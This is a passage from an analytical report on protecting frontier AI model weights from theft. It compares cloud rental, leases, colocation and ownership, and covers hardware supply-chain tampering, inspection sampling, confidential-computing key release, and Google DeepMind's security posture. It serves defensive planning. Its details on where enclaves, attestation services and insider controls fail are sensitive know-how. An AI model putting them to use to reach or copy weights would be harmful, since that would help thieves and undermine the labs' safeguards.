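Supermicro (2021) called the new article a "mishmash" and said the government had never contacted it about any such investigation. An outside security firm had examined its products and found no malicious chips. The NSA told Bloomberg that it couldn't confirm the incident had happened. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, noted that the article relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources and didn't advance the earlier claims about Apple and Amazon. No alleged spy chip had turned up in public.

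The companies' denials were specific and on the record, and Bloomberg never produced a board that others could examine. The FBI may well have investigated Supermicro without finding any chips. Still, the companies had commercial reasons to deny the story, and an intelligence agency might keep a real discovery secret. A lab choosing a server maker should therefore treat the attack as possible but unproven.

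Supermicro also said in its reply that it had retired an old website for updates in favour of "newer, secure (HTTPS) technology". HTTPS encrypts a download and helps show that it comes from the right site. Without it, an attacker could more easily replace a firmware file on its way to a customer, with no need to add a chip to the hardware. This supports Schneier's point about easier methods.

### Equipment opened on its way to the customer

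The evidence for tampering during delivery is much stronger. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 NSA document that Edward Snowden had leaked. It describes staff intercepting shipments of servers and routers, installing implants that gave the agency access, then repacking the equipment and sending it on to the agency's targets.

The manufacturer need not know about such an operation, and a factory inspection would miss it. But the interceptor has to know which machines are going to the target. Owning a data center could make them easier to identify, because the lab's name and address may be on the order. A cloud company buys machines for many customers, so an interceptor may not know which machines will hold a particular lab's weights. That advantage disappears if the cloud company announces a campus for one lab and has the servers delivered there.

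An owner can choose the carrier, use tamper-evident seals, compare serial numbers on arrival, and check the firmware before connecting a machine to the management network. A tenant on rented servers would have to ask its operator to do all this and trust that it did.

### Parts made in China

IAPS reports that AI data centers depend on some components from China and considers Chinese-made hardware especially risky, though it warns that products from elsewhere may also be vulnerable. It wants governments to map these dependencies and then move supply chains to more trusted countries. It suggests that the US Commerce Department do the mapping and use trade rules to discourage purchases from China. If governments still need to map these dependencies, a lab is unlikely to find a complete map to use when choosing suppliers.

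The risk from a Chinese part depends on what the part can do. A transformer with no electronics can fail, but it can't read data. A controller on the out-of-band network might give an intruder a route to the servers. China could also stop selling spare parts, which would make even the plain transformer an availability problem.

A lab that buys its own equipment can specify the country of manufacture in its orders. If enough customers do this, they can change a supplier's behaviour. According to Data Center Dynamics, Supermicro moved manufacturing out of China after the 2018 article because of customers' concerns, though the company continued to deny the story. But the country of manufacture gives only limited assurance, because the factory may use parts from elsewhere and, as the NSA document shows, somebody can alter a machine after it ships.

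### What an owner can control on the building site

Under the ICD 705 rules that Thiergart and colleagues adopt, Red Zones can't have windows unless a safety code requires them, and any such windows must be shielded and impossible to open. Every entrance needs a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops one person from following another inside. Alarms need a response within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the facility stores its protected material.

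The US Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) sets more detailed rules for the building site. Each project needs a construction security plan and a site security manager, who inspects the work periodically and reports violations within three business days. The Society of American Military Engineers describes the plan as a living document that covers everything from workers' clearances to the sourcing and handling of materials. The plan must also control site access and protect the drawings, which nobody may send unencrypted over an unprotected system.

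US companies must do the design and construction, using US citizens, permanent residents or certain other protected people. The official who approves the facility can allow exceptions if the plan includes other safeguards. In the United States, the standard doesn't require every worker on a new building to have a security clearance. The workers who close up the walls and do the other finishing work are among the last people who can see what is inside a wall. Abroad, they must have Secret clearances unless the plan provides escorts or another safeguard.

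These rules would be hard to follow on a site with 6,000 workers, and a spy with permanent residency would satisfy the nationality rule. The site security manager's inspections would then matter more than workers' nationality. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that SL5 may need an updated version of ICD 705 with additions for AI data centers.

Large campuses also open in stages, so builders may be working on one hall while a model is being trained in another. For renovations inside a working secure facility, the Intelligence Community standard requires workers to have clearances or cleared escorts. Escorts may need less access to secrets if a barrier separates the construction from the protected area. A lab could save money by designing that barrier into the first phase.

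The standard warns that adding radio shielding after construction costs significantly more than including it at the start, and IAPS makes the same argument about data-center security in general. If a lab buys a finished building that lacks these features, it has to pay the higher price to add them or do without.

### Checking the machines on arrival

An owner can take a server apart before accepting it, which a cloud company is unlikely to let a tenant do. Thiergart and colleagues propose that the lab test a sample of accelerators to confirm that their security features work. For example, an accelerator should stop the server's main processor from reading protected memory, and it should reject unsigned firmware. They also propose physically inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

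A sample works much better against widespread tampering than against a few altered machines. Suppose that the lab inspects a random share *s* of its accelerators, that someone has altered *k* of them, and that an inspector recognises an altered one with probability *d*. The chance of finding at least one is approximately

*P* = 1 − (1 − *sd*)^*k*.

For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, a 1% sample means inspecting 1,000. The table shows the chance of finding at least one altered accelerator.

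| Altered accelerators | Inspector always recognises one | Inspector recognises half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 99% |

Even with perfect inspections, the lab would have to examine about 26,000 accelerators to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten altered ones. A sample could therefore expose a factory that altered a whole production run, but it would probably miss an agency that tampered with a few boxes in transit. A large model's weights are usually spread across many accelerators, so an altered accelerator might hold only part of them. A single altered BMC could be more useful to a thief if it gave access to other machines.

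The 50% recognition rate may be too high. Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips pass manufacturers' tests and later produce wrong answers without warning. Those tests miss faults that nobody tried to hide, so a concealed circuit should be harder to find. Engineers might also mistake the errors it causes for an ordinary defect.

An inspector using an X-ray also needs to know what the board should look like. The maker is the obvious source of that information, but it is one of the parties the lab is checking. An independent laboratory could compare several boards and look for differences, though it would find none if the factory had altered them all in the same way.

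Inspection has to continue after the campus opens because failed hardware must be replaced. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware failures at this scale occur daily and sometimes hourly. Even the lowest replacement rate assumed earlier for Abilene would bring in 4,000 new accelerators a year. A technician under pressure to restart a training run may be tempted to install a part before anyone has examined it.

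### Few suppliers and little bargaining power

A lab can change its drywall contractor much more easily than its accelerator maker. Because there are so few hardware vendors, a lab that owns its whole site still has the weak bargaining position that the Foundation for American Innovation described. The foundation also advises operators to vet their firmware providers, but finding a problem is of limited use if the lab has nobody else to buy from.

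High demand for AI hardware adds to the security risk. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured, partly because manufacturers have had to shorten their development cycles. A customer who asks for another month of security testing may lose the machines to a buyer willing to take them immediately.

Thiergart and colleagues want labs to ask for security features before tapeout, when the maker sends a finished chip design to the factory. These include a built-in identity that the accelerator can prove to others, memory that it can block the rest of the server from accessing, and encrypted links to other accelerators. The maker can't add such circuits to finished chips, and developing them takes years, so a lab that waits until it has a building may only be able to buy chips that lack them. The draft says it is an open question whether suitable accelerators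 will be available in time.

The draft also calls for labs to use several suppliers where feasible, and to take other precautions where the market is too small. The lab has to make contractors pass its security rules down to subcontractors, and it has to investigate fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. If the lab buys a server from an assembler, a fourth party might make the power supply and a fifth party the chip inside it. If the lab had ten direct suppliers and every supplier had ten of its own, there would be 100 fourth parties and 1,000 fifth parties. Few labs could investigate them all, and many would have no reason to answer the lab's questions.

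Thiergart and colleagues would even assign sensitivity levels to outside developers who work on critical components. A chip maker might agree to vet its engineers for its largest customers but could easily refuse a smaller buyer. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme offers vetted chip manufacturing, but private companies can use it only when they are contracting for the government.

A hyperscaler has more ways to check its suppliers. AWS said in its reply to Bloomberg that it investigates all hardware and software before putting them into service and regularly audits its suppliers. It also designs some of its own processors, servers and network equipment, so its engineers know what should be on those boards. This is the company's own account, written to defend its reputation, but few labs could claim the same. A lab could hire an outside testing laboratory to do some of these checks,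 but then another company would be handling its machines.

A lab that met all the draft's requirements would still depend on its accelerator maker. Under the draft, accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so a stolen signing key would threaten both owned and rented clusters.

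## Ask whether a lease or encryption would remove the same trust

Buying a data center mainly removes the landlord and the operator from the trusted computing base, while the chip maker stays in it. A lab may be able to remove much of the same trust without buying one. It could rent a building and run everything inside it, or rent servers and encrypt the weights so that the operator can't read them.

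### A lease under which the lab runs the site

Suppose a lab rents a whole building, installs its own servers, and employs the guards, technicians and engineers itself. The cloud company's administrators, the facility operator and the remote-hands technicians lose their access, and the landlord's staff have no badges or logins. Day to day, the people who can reach the machines are the same as if the lab owned the building.

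Colocation removes less of this trust. A tenant might lock its racks in a mesh cage and post its own guard at the gate. But the colocation company would still control the front door, the power and the space above the cage, and other tenants' technicians could walk past the cage.

A tenant that runs the whole building still has a landlord with legal rights. Leases vary, but a commercial landlord can usually enter after giving notice, for example to inspect the building, make repairs or show it to a lender, and without notice in an emergency. If the tenant stops paying, the landlord can end the lease and take the building back, generally by going to court.

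The ordinary right of entry is the easiest to limit. The lease could require the landlord's staff to have an escort and forbid them to open a rack. Emergency entry is harder to limit, because waiting for an escort during a flood could make the damage worse. The lab could keep enough of its own staff on site at all hours to accompany anyone who comes in, and inspect the racks afterwards. Buying the building wouldn't eliminate all emergency visits, since firefighters would still need to enter.

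Repossession is slow enough that a financially healthy lab would have time to erase its drives. The danger is greater if the lab has run out of money and laid off the people who would erase them. An owner with a mortgage faces a similar problem because its lender can foreclose.

Officials could also use the landlord's right of entry to get into the building without going through the lab.

The lab has the most bargaining power before it signs a lease, because afterward the landlord has little reason to give up a right of entry. The Security Industry Association (2026), a trade body, recommends that security staff help choose a site before anyone buys land or signs a lease.

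### Whether SL5 requires ownership

The SL5 draft never requires a lab to own its facility. Thiergart and colleagues specify how to build a Red Zone, who may enter it and who accredits it, and a tenant could meet all of these requirements. They also let the SL5 Network extend to remote offices, such as one in San Francisco, without specifying who must own the building.

They do require more control than many ordinary leases would provide. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a continuous barrier, so a mesh cage in a shared hall wouldn't qualify. The escort rule applies to landlords too, and a landlord that monitored the temperature with wireless sensors would have to remove them.

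Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. If they choose a building, a lab could still rent one but couldn't share it with other tenants.

Colocation providers took part in the technical work on the draft, and they would lose customers if the standard required ownership. A sceptic could therefore discount the draft's omission of the subject. The draft also states that many other controls are necessary for SL5 and that it will be revised. However, this version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, as buying or building a data center does, so one would expect it to include ownership if its authors considered that essential.

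### How an encrypted model gets its key

Confidential computing is designed to prevent the operator from reading the weights, even though the operator still controls the machines. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (an AI security company now called Irregular), describes how this can work for inference.

The technique relies on an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a machine whose memory even the operating system can't read. The weights reach the enclave encrypted, so the lab has to get the key to the enclave without also giving it to the operator. The paper's reference design does this in roughly the following steps:

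1. The lab builds a program that can load and run the model, and calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The program itself contains no secrets.
2. The lab encrypts the weights and stores them with the operator. It puts the key in a key management service, with a rule that only a program with the right fingerprint may receive it.
3. The operator's server starts the program in an enclave. The hardware takes fingerprints of the program and the software beneath it.
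4. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the fingerprints and the public key.
5. The key service checks the signature and the fingerprints. If they are correct, it encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
6. The enclave uses its private key to recover the weights' key, and then decrypts the weights.

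The operator carries the messages between the enclave and the key service and could copy all of them, but the copies wouldn't help because the private key never leaves the enclave. If the operator put its own public key in the attestation document, the signature would no longer match. If it altered the program, the fingerprint would change and the key service would refuse the request.

All this depends on who controls the key service. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the company could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. An intruder who took over the lab's administrator account could also decrypt them by editing the rules. The lab could instead run the service on its own machine, which would remove the cloud company's access. The lab would then have to protect the connection and write the software that checks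 attestation documents, and a mistake in that software could let in a fake enclave.

A third option is to run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this is effectively necessary to meet RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5. This design is harder to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they shut down.

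The lab also has to keep the list of approved fingerprints up to date. If it replaces a program that has a security flaw but leaves the old fingerprint on the list, an attacker could start the old program, obtain the key through the normal process, and then exploit the flaw to get the weights.

### What the operator can't see, and whom the lab still has to trust

When the system works, an administrator with full control of the server can't read the enclave's memory or attach debugging tools to it. The operator can still switch the machine off and see roughly how much data goes in and out, and when. It can also keep a copy of the encrypted weights in case somebody later steals the key or breaks the encryption.

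The lab has to trust the hardware makers more than before. Someone who stole the key that signs attestation documents could forge one and use it to request the key that decrypts the weights. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, some of the protection depends on an enclave in the server's main processor, according to Thiergart and colleagues, so the processor's maker belongs in the trusted computing base too. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the main processor.

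A cloud company that designs its own enclave hardware, as Amazon does with Nitro, stays in the base as a hardware maker.

The lab must also trust the program in the enclave, because it has to decrypt the weights. A bug in the program or in any software library it uses could leak them. An attacker who controlled the computer that built the program could add malicious code before the lab calculated the fingerprint, and the malicious version would pass every later check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which several parties build the program separately and check that they get identical files.

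Checking each piece of code carefully may not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues warn of attacks that combine several permitted operations to smuggle out data, and say current products have no mechanism to prevent them.

A lab could buy some of the software it needs, but that could add another company to its trusted computing base. NVIDIA's reference design has a separate role for the supplier of the software that checks machines and releases keys. If that supplier turned hostile, it might release a key to the wrong machine.

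NVIDIA, which sells confidential computing technology, reports that it slows inference only slightly, with speeds of up to 98% of normal. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would lose the equivalent of 2,000. Because 98% is the upper figure, some workloads may lose more.

The technique is harder to use for training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover only inference, and leave out the security of the links between accelerators. A training run may use thousands of linked accelerators, and researchers change its code far more often than they would change a program that only loads a finished model. Each change would need a new fingerprint and, ideally, a new audit. VentureBeat describes rack-scale encryption in NVIDIA's newer Rubin systems, which should help with the links inside a rack, but a large training cluster also has links between racks.

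Labs also use several kinds of chip, and the weights are only as safe as the least protected machine that holds them. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 reported in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPU accelerators did not yet support confidential computing, and that Anthropic was using them alongside chips from Amazon and NVIDIA. That may have changed, so a lab would need to check each kind of chip it plans to rent. If any of them lacked this protection, the lab would still have to trust the operator of those machines to keep the weights confidential.

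### When the operator has the hardware in hand

Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats their confidential computing is meant to resist. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to the hardware could defeat some commercial designs. The technique is still useful because most intruders never get near the machine. But RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attacks, so a product that excludes them can't meet those levels on its own.

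The limitation matters most on rented servers, because the operator's technicians handle the hardware every day. They can claim a server has failed and take it to a workshop where the lab has no camera, and an operator that wants to steal the weights can give its engineers as much time as they need.

Physical control reduces the risk even when a server is encrypted. Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile person who reaches a server has a 20% chance of defeating its encryption. An operator's technician is almost certain to reach one, so his overall chance is about 20%. If a landlord's employee has only a 2% chance of being alone with a server, his overall chance is 0.4%. The real chances would depend on the attacker's skill and time with the server.

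Physical access to one machine could also endanger others. If an attacker extracted the signing key from a genuine chip, he might be able to impersonate an approved machine elsewhere. The lab's key service could reduce this risk by accepting only chips that the lab had installed and could account for, which is easier when the lab controls the building.

Encryption is also useful in a data center the lab owns, because it can protect the weights from the lab's own administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to keep the weights inaccessible even to itself, starting with the first training run. Neither a lease nor ownership can do this, because both leave the lab's staff in charge of servers that hold readable weights.

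The table shows what each person could do if he were hostile, assuming the encryption has no flaw he can exploit remotely and the lab controls the keys.

| Person | Lab-run lease without encryption | Rented servers with encryption | Lab-run lease with encryption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud company's administrator | Has no login | Can't read the weights | Has no login |
| Operator's technician | Isn't on site | Could attempt a physical attack | Isn't on site |
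| Landlord's employee in an emergency | Might reach a readable server | Could attempt a physical attack | Could attempt a physical attack, probably in a hurry |
| Lab's own administrator | Can read the weights | Can't read them if the lab has locked itself out | Can't read them if the lab has locked itself out |
| Chip maker's engineer with a signing key | Could sign malicious firmware | Could sign malicious firmware | Could sign malicious firmware |

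If a lab can afford a lease or encryption but not both, the better choice depends on whom it fears. Encryption on rented servers is a reasonable defence against hackers and individual administrators. A lab that fears the operator itself would do better to use a lease to take over the building and the servers.

### RAND's purpose-built design

Leasing and encryption both start from ordinary servers and add protection. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Steve Comer of RAND and William Young, a security consultant, argue that this approach has limited potential against nation-states. They began with the losses that the data center had to prevent, then removed every step and feature that its job didn't require. The resulting design had custom equipment, fixed software, no networking and very few people on site, and it had to tolerate delays and interruptions. That tolerance probably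 makes it easier to keep people out, because nobody has to rush in whenever a machine fails.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a similar approach for facilities that run finished models at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts. It uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, so an attacker can't send commands back along an outgoing line. Engineers would also use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important components behave as specified. They would design everything for the purpose, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

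A design with fewer features gives an attacker fewer ways in, and a proof can rule out whole classes of mistakes. This could reduce the hardware and software that have to work correctly, which would shrink the trusted computing base in a way that owning or leasing a data center can't. The lab would still depend on whoever made the custom parts, and a proof covers only the properties in its specification.

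RAND says that such data centers can be built today with proven technologies. Its 2024 report said that SL5 was not yet possible, but the new claim covers a much narrower use. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

An AI lab that serves millions of customers over the internet could hardly work under those limits, and its researchers couldn't train new models on fixed software. The lab might keep its most dangerous finished model in such a facility, but it would have to train the model elsewhere first, and people at that site could steal the weights before they reached the secure facility. The proposal's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so a lab that needs a building this year probably can't order one.

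## Judge a lab that belongs to a cloud company

A few labs don't need to commission a data center because they belong to companies that build them. Google DeepMind is the clearest example. It develops the Gemini models, and its parent company designs its own servers and runs most of the data centers that house them. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also run data centers and train their own models.

A lab that belongs to a cloud company normally has no outside operator running its machines. The theft that Habryka described also doesn't apply, because Google's executives can't steal weights that Google already owns. But the parent's staff still have access to the machines, and the parent has far more staff than a lab does.

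### Google's own hardware and software

Google describes its defences in an overview, last updated in June 2024, for security executives, architects and auditors. The overview is Google's account of its own security, and it covers the company's infrastructure in general, so DeepMind's training clusters may differ.

Google designs its server boards and network equipment, and vets the companies that supply the components. Google says on its data-center website that designing its own hardware lets its engineers leave out unnecessary components that might introduce vulnerabilities. A lab that buys standard servers gets whatever management features the maker included for all its customers.

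Google also designs Titan, a security chip that is the hardware root of trust in its servers. When a server starts, Google checks each stage of the startup software. Each server has a unique identity, which Google can tie to the chip and to the software the server started. Only machines running the intended software and firmware can get credentials for the production network, where Google's services run. Automated systems remove or repair a machine that fails the check, and Google can revoke its identity centrally.

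Suppose a dishonest technician installs altered firmware on one server. If the checks work as Google describes, the server won't get the credentials it needs to request model weights or anything else from other machines. The technician would need an accomplice who could get the altered firmware approved.

Google's job scheduler, Borg, has a similar check. Before a program runs as a production service, Google verifies that it came from source code that somebody reviewed. An engineer therefore can't write a program that copies the weights and run it in production unless someone else has reviewed the code. Google also monitors its administrators, automates tasks that used to need privileged access, and requires a second person's approval for "certain sensitive actions". Google doesn't specify whether reading a model's weights is one of them.

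Google has its own fibre backbone and encrypts traffic between services in different data centers, which protects against the kind of tapping the NSA documents described. Inside a data center, Google exempts some high-performance workloads from encryption if their traffic stays within the site's physical security. A large training run seems a natural candidate, though Google doesn't say whether DeepMind's runs are exempt. If they are, the security of their traffic depends more on the guards and technicians inside the building.

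### Suppliers that a new site would still need

A lab that bought a campus could hire its own guards and administrators, but it couldn't quickly design its own servers and chips. The table compares a typical new site with a data center that Google owns.

| Dependency | New site that a lab owns and runs | Google DeepMind in Google's own data center |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server boards | Outside maker | Google, with outside component suppliers |
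| Root-of-trust chip | Usually an outside maker | Google |
| Accelerators | Usually Nvidia | Google and Broadcom, for Google's own chips |
| Chip factories | Outside companies | Outside companies |
| Job scheduler | Lab, often with outside software | Google |
| Links between sites | Usually carriers | Google's backbone |
| Server administrators | Lab | Google |
| Outsiders running their own programs | Usually none | Google Cloud's customers |

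The in-house boards probably make the most difference. Google can inspect a board against its own drawings instead of relying on a maker to describe a genuine one. It can also choose which management features to include and fix its own firmware without waiting for a company like AMI or Supermicro.

Google still has to trust an outside company when it uses its own accelerators, called TPUs. It has developed them with the chip company Broadcom since 2016, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*. Broadcom's engineers may therefore be able to alter a design before it reaches the factory. At least for the work it runs on TPUs, Google has replaced its dependence on Nvidia with a smaller dependence on Broadcom. It can also ask for security features while a chip is being designed, when most labs have little influence.

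### What belonging to Google adds

Google's definition of insider risk covers current and former employees, contractors and other business partners who have or had authorised access. The number who could access Gemini's weights is not public, but it must be much smaller than Google's workforce, since most employees have no reason to use the machines that hold the weights.

However, counting only DeepMind's own administrators would give too low a number. Engineers who maintain Borg, the storage system or Titan's firmware serve all of Google, and a malicious change by one of them could affect DeepMind too. Because Google reviews code, such an engineer would have to fool or recruit a reviewer. Theft by staff has already happened at Google, although the engineer Thiergart cites took chip-design documents, not weights.

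Google also rents computers to the public. It spreads customers' data and its own across shared machines, and separates them only in specific circumstances. Several layers of isolation keep one program from interfering with another, and the most sensitive services, such as the scheduler, run on dedicated machines. Still, a spy can become a Google Cloud customer and legally run his own programs while he looks for a flaw in those layers, without the break-in he would need at a site that served only one lab.

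Google sells customers enclaves that help isolate their work from Google's own administrators. DeepMind would have good reason to use the same technique. But elsiejang1's newsletter reported that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, so it may not be available on the chips where DeepMind needs it most.

Finally, DeepMind can't choose another operator. An independent lab that dislikes its cloud company's security can threaten to move, or pay for stricter rules. DeepMind has to persuade its parent, Google, which also wants to sell cloud services, launch products and control costs. If Google decided to run Gemini on another company's machines to meet demand, DeepMind's security staff could object but might not be able to stop it.

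### The security level Google DeepMind aims at

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) links security to what a model can do. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, defines a set of Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. Google DeepMind recommends a minimum security level for each:

| What the model can do | Recommended security |
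| --- | --- |
| Significantly help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, cyberattacks, or large-scale manipulation | Security Level 2+ |
| Substantially accelerate AI development | Security Level 3 |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Security Level 4 |

The numbers follow RAND's scale. Google DeepMind added "2+", which starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These measures include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for people with sensitive access, and 24-hour incident response.

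None of Google DeepMind's recommendations is SL5. The company acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal models that are good at cyberattacks, but it thinks stronger security probably isn't worth the "costs to innovation", partly because defenders could use AI too. It recommends SL4 for fully automated research but stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt it.

These levels are also loosely defined and applied. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its list of concrete measures, so two companies could both claim SL3 with different defences. Google DeepMind can also accept a lower level if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because it matches competitors' security for similar models. In a race, that could let the least careful company set the standard. However, Google DeepMind says its actual security may commonly exceed the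 recommended minimums.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomed Security Level 2+ but found the new governance section thin and external accountability limited. This matters more for a lab with an in-house operator, because a lab that rents servers can demand evidence from its cloud company and compare it with what competitors offer, while DeepMind and its operator answer to the same board.

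In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare several ways to add outside checks. They rate self-regulation lowest for security. Their strictest option gives a government regulator the power to inspect sites, run its own penetration tests and suspend operations, but they expect it to burden companies the most. They also suggest giving AI developers more access to government vetting of personnel, which would be especially useful to a company with as many insiders as Google.

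### Buildings and machines that hyperscalers rent

Google says in its security overview that it hosts some servers in other companies' data centers, where it adds its own cameras, metal detectors, biometric checks and network connections. Those companies' staff could still try to reach a server, but Google's cameras would record them and the companies couldn't edit the footage. Google doesn't say whether any of these sites hold Gemini's weights.

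The largest published sums need more careful reading. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that Google had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*, by the newsletter writer Sean (2026), puts the total at $48.0 billion on 30 September 2026, with another $27.7 billion promised. Sean's figures come from a filing by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

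Google gives these guarantees to sell TPUs. Barchart's *Google Piles On Off-Balance-Sheet Risk to Fuel Its AI Chip Push* describes how the cloud company Fluidstack leases data centers from developers, fills them with TPUs and rents the capacity to Anthropic. Because Google promises to pay the rent if Fluidstack can't, lenders charge the developers less. Google also received the right to buy shares in some of the developers, including a stake that could reach about 14% of TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner.

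A guarantee doesn't by itself put Google's weights in the building or give its staff a login. No public evidence places Gemini's weights at these sites, though Anthropic's may well go to the ones it uses. If a tenant defaults, Google pays the rent and takes over the halls. It might then want to use them for its own models, and would have to trust builders that someone else had hired. Google seems to think a default unlikely, since it recorded a liability of only $815 million, less than 2% of its maximum exposure at the time.

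Barchart reports that Google itself had signed $85.2 billion of data-center leases that had not yet begun. Google could eventually put Gemini in these buildings, but the total doesn't show which buildings would house it or who will run them.

Google's deal with SpaceX bears more directly on the weights. SpaceX merged in February 2026 with xAI, which develops the competing Grok models. According to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*, Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs in xAI's data centers from October 2026 to June 2029 for $920 million a month, or about $30 billion in total. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after the end of 2026.

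Google Cloud told reporters that it needed "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for business customers. Google might run Gemini on SpaceX's machines, which would put the model's weights in a competitor's data center. Or it could move other customers' work to SpaceX and run Gemini on the Google machines this frees. Neither company has said which. Shah (2026) reports in *Google to pay SpaceX $920 million monthly for AI compute hardware* that SpaceX also hadn't specified the data center.

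If Gemini does run there, SpaceX is the kind of institutional insider that DeepMind otherwise avoids, a competitor that controls the building and knows how to use stolen weights. Confidential computing on the Nvidia GPUs would help, but SpaceX's staff would still have physical access to the hardware. In November 2026 Elon Musk wrote that Google was interested in renting more capacity, according to *Musk says Google is interested in renting more computing capacity from SpaceX* (2026), although Google had not confirmed this.

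Meta rents on an even larger scale. As of 30 June 2026, it had committed to $279 billion of leases that had not yet begun, for data centers, colocation and some network infrastructure, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Meta未来数据中心租赁承诺增至2790亿美元 环比增长53%* (2026). Dina wrote in *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* (2026) that Meta had shifted these leases off its balance sheet, which doesn't mean it sold existing buildings. Meta added another $68 billion in July, for leases due to start in 2027 and 2028. No model weights can be in space that Meta hasn't yet occupied, and it isn't known which models will go there.

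Meta has one advantage over Google. As of July 2026, it used its machines mainly for its own products and didn't sell computing to outsiders, according to The Insider's *Meta потратит $279 млрд на аренду дата-центров ИИ*. A spy therefore couldn't rent space on Meta's servers, but might rent the cage next to Meta's in a colocation building.

Microsoft rents servers on a large scale from CoreWeave, which rents most of its buildings. The security of any weights Microsoft sent there would depend on CoreWeave's administrators and perhaps on a landlord's guards. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft has sent the weights of its own frontier models there.

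Amazon designs much of its own hardware, so its position in the data centers it owns resembles Google's, but it also leases data centers. Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, counts about $1.3 trillion of data-center leases that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had signed but not begun. Outsiders can't tell from that total whether Amazon's most advanced models will run in leased buildings.

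| Arrangement | Reported size | Are the company's frontier weights there? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's rent guarantees | $48.0 billion, plus $27.7 billion promised | No public sign of it |
| Google's own future leases | $85.2 billion | Not yet; future use unknown |
| Google's rental from SpaceX | About $30 billion | Unknown, but plausible |
| Meta's future leases | $279 billion | Not yet; future use unknown |
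| Microsoft's rental from CoreWeave | About 67% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue | Unknown |
| Amazon's future leases | Part of the $1.3 trillion | Not yet; future use unknown |

### Does size help or hurt?

One view is that labs like DeepMind are in the best position in the industry to trust their compute. Their parent companies have removed the outside operator, much of the firmware supply chain and, in Google's case, most of the dependence on Nvidia. They can also afford security teams that a young lab would take years to build, and a rival trying to tamper with DeepMind's servers would have to get past engineers who designed the boards.

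The opposing view is that these labs have the largest insider problem because their parent companies are so large. When more people work near the machines, a foreign intelligence service has more people to bribe or threaten. Size also makes it harder to know who does what. The Pentagon's IT agency was unaware of Microsoft's digital escorts, and a lab inside a company that large might not know everyone who maintains its machines either.

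The two views are compatible because the first is mainly about suppliers and the second is about people. The illustrative odds used earlier for Abilene gave about a 3% chance of theft a year with 300 people. With 3,000 people at a hyperscaler, the same odds give about 26%. To get back to 3%, the controls at a hyperscaler such as Google would have to make each person ten times less likely to succeed.

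Code review, automation and two-person approval could plausibly achieve that, particularly against someone acting alone. But they protect the weights only where the company enforces them on everyone with access. Google has described its controls well but has not disclosed how many people can bypass them or how often they fail. There is therefore strong evidence that DeepMind depends on fewer hardware suppliers than a new lab-owned site would, but only weak evidence on whether its weights are safer from a bribed employee.

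Google could also lose part of its hardware advantage by moving some work to SpaceX. Google's boards and guards would no longer protect a copy of Gemini on a rented server, and a thief would need to steal only that copy to get the model.

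## Compare the arrangements with a worked count

A lab without a parent like Google has to choose between renting, leasing and owning. Suppose Lab H needs 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers. It encrypts the links between its sites with its own keys but doesn't use confidential computing, so anyone who controls a running server can read the weights. Any cloud company Lab H uses owns the buildings it operates in, and Lab H runs any campus it owns. The table also includes a version of Lab H that is a division of a company like Google.

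Each cell names whoever employs, hires or supplies the party. C means the party could copy the weights, I means it could alter them, and A means it could stop the cluster.

| Party | Could break | Public cloud | Colocation | Lab-run lease | Self-owned campus | Hyperscaler-owned lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers and executives | C, I, A | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab | Parent |
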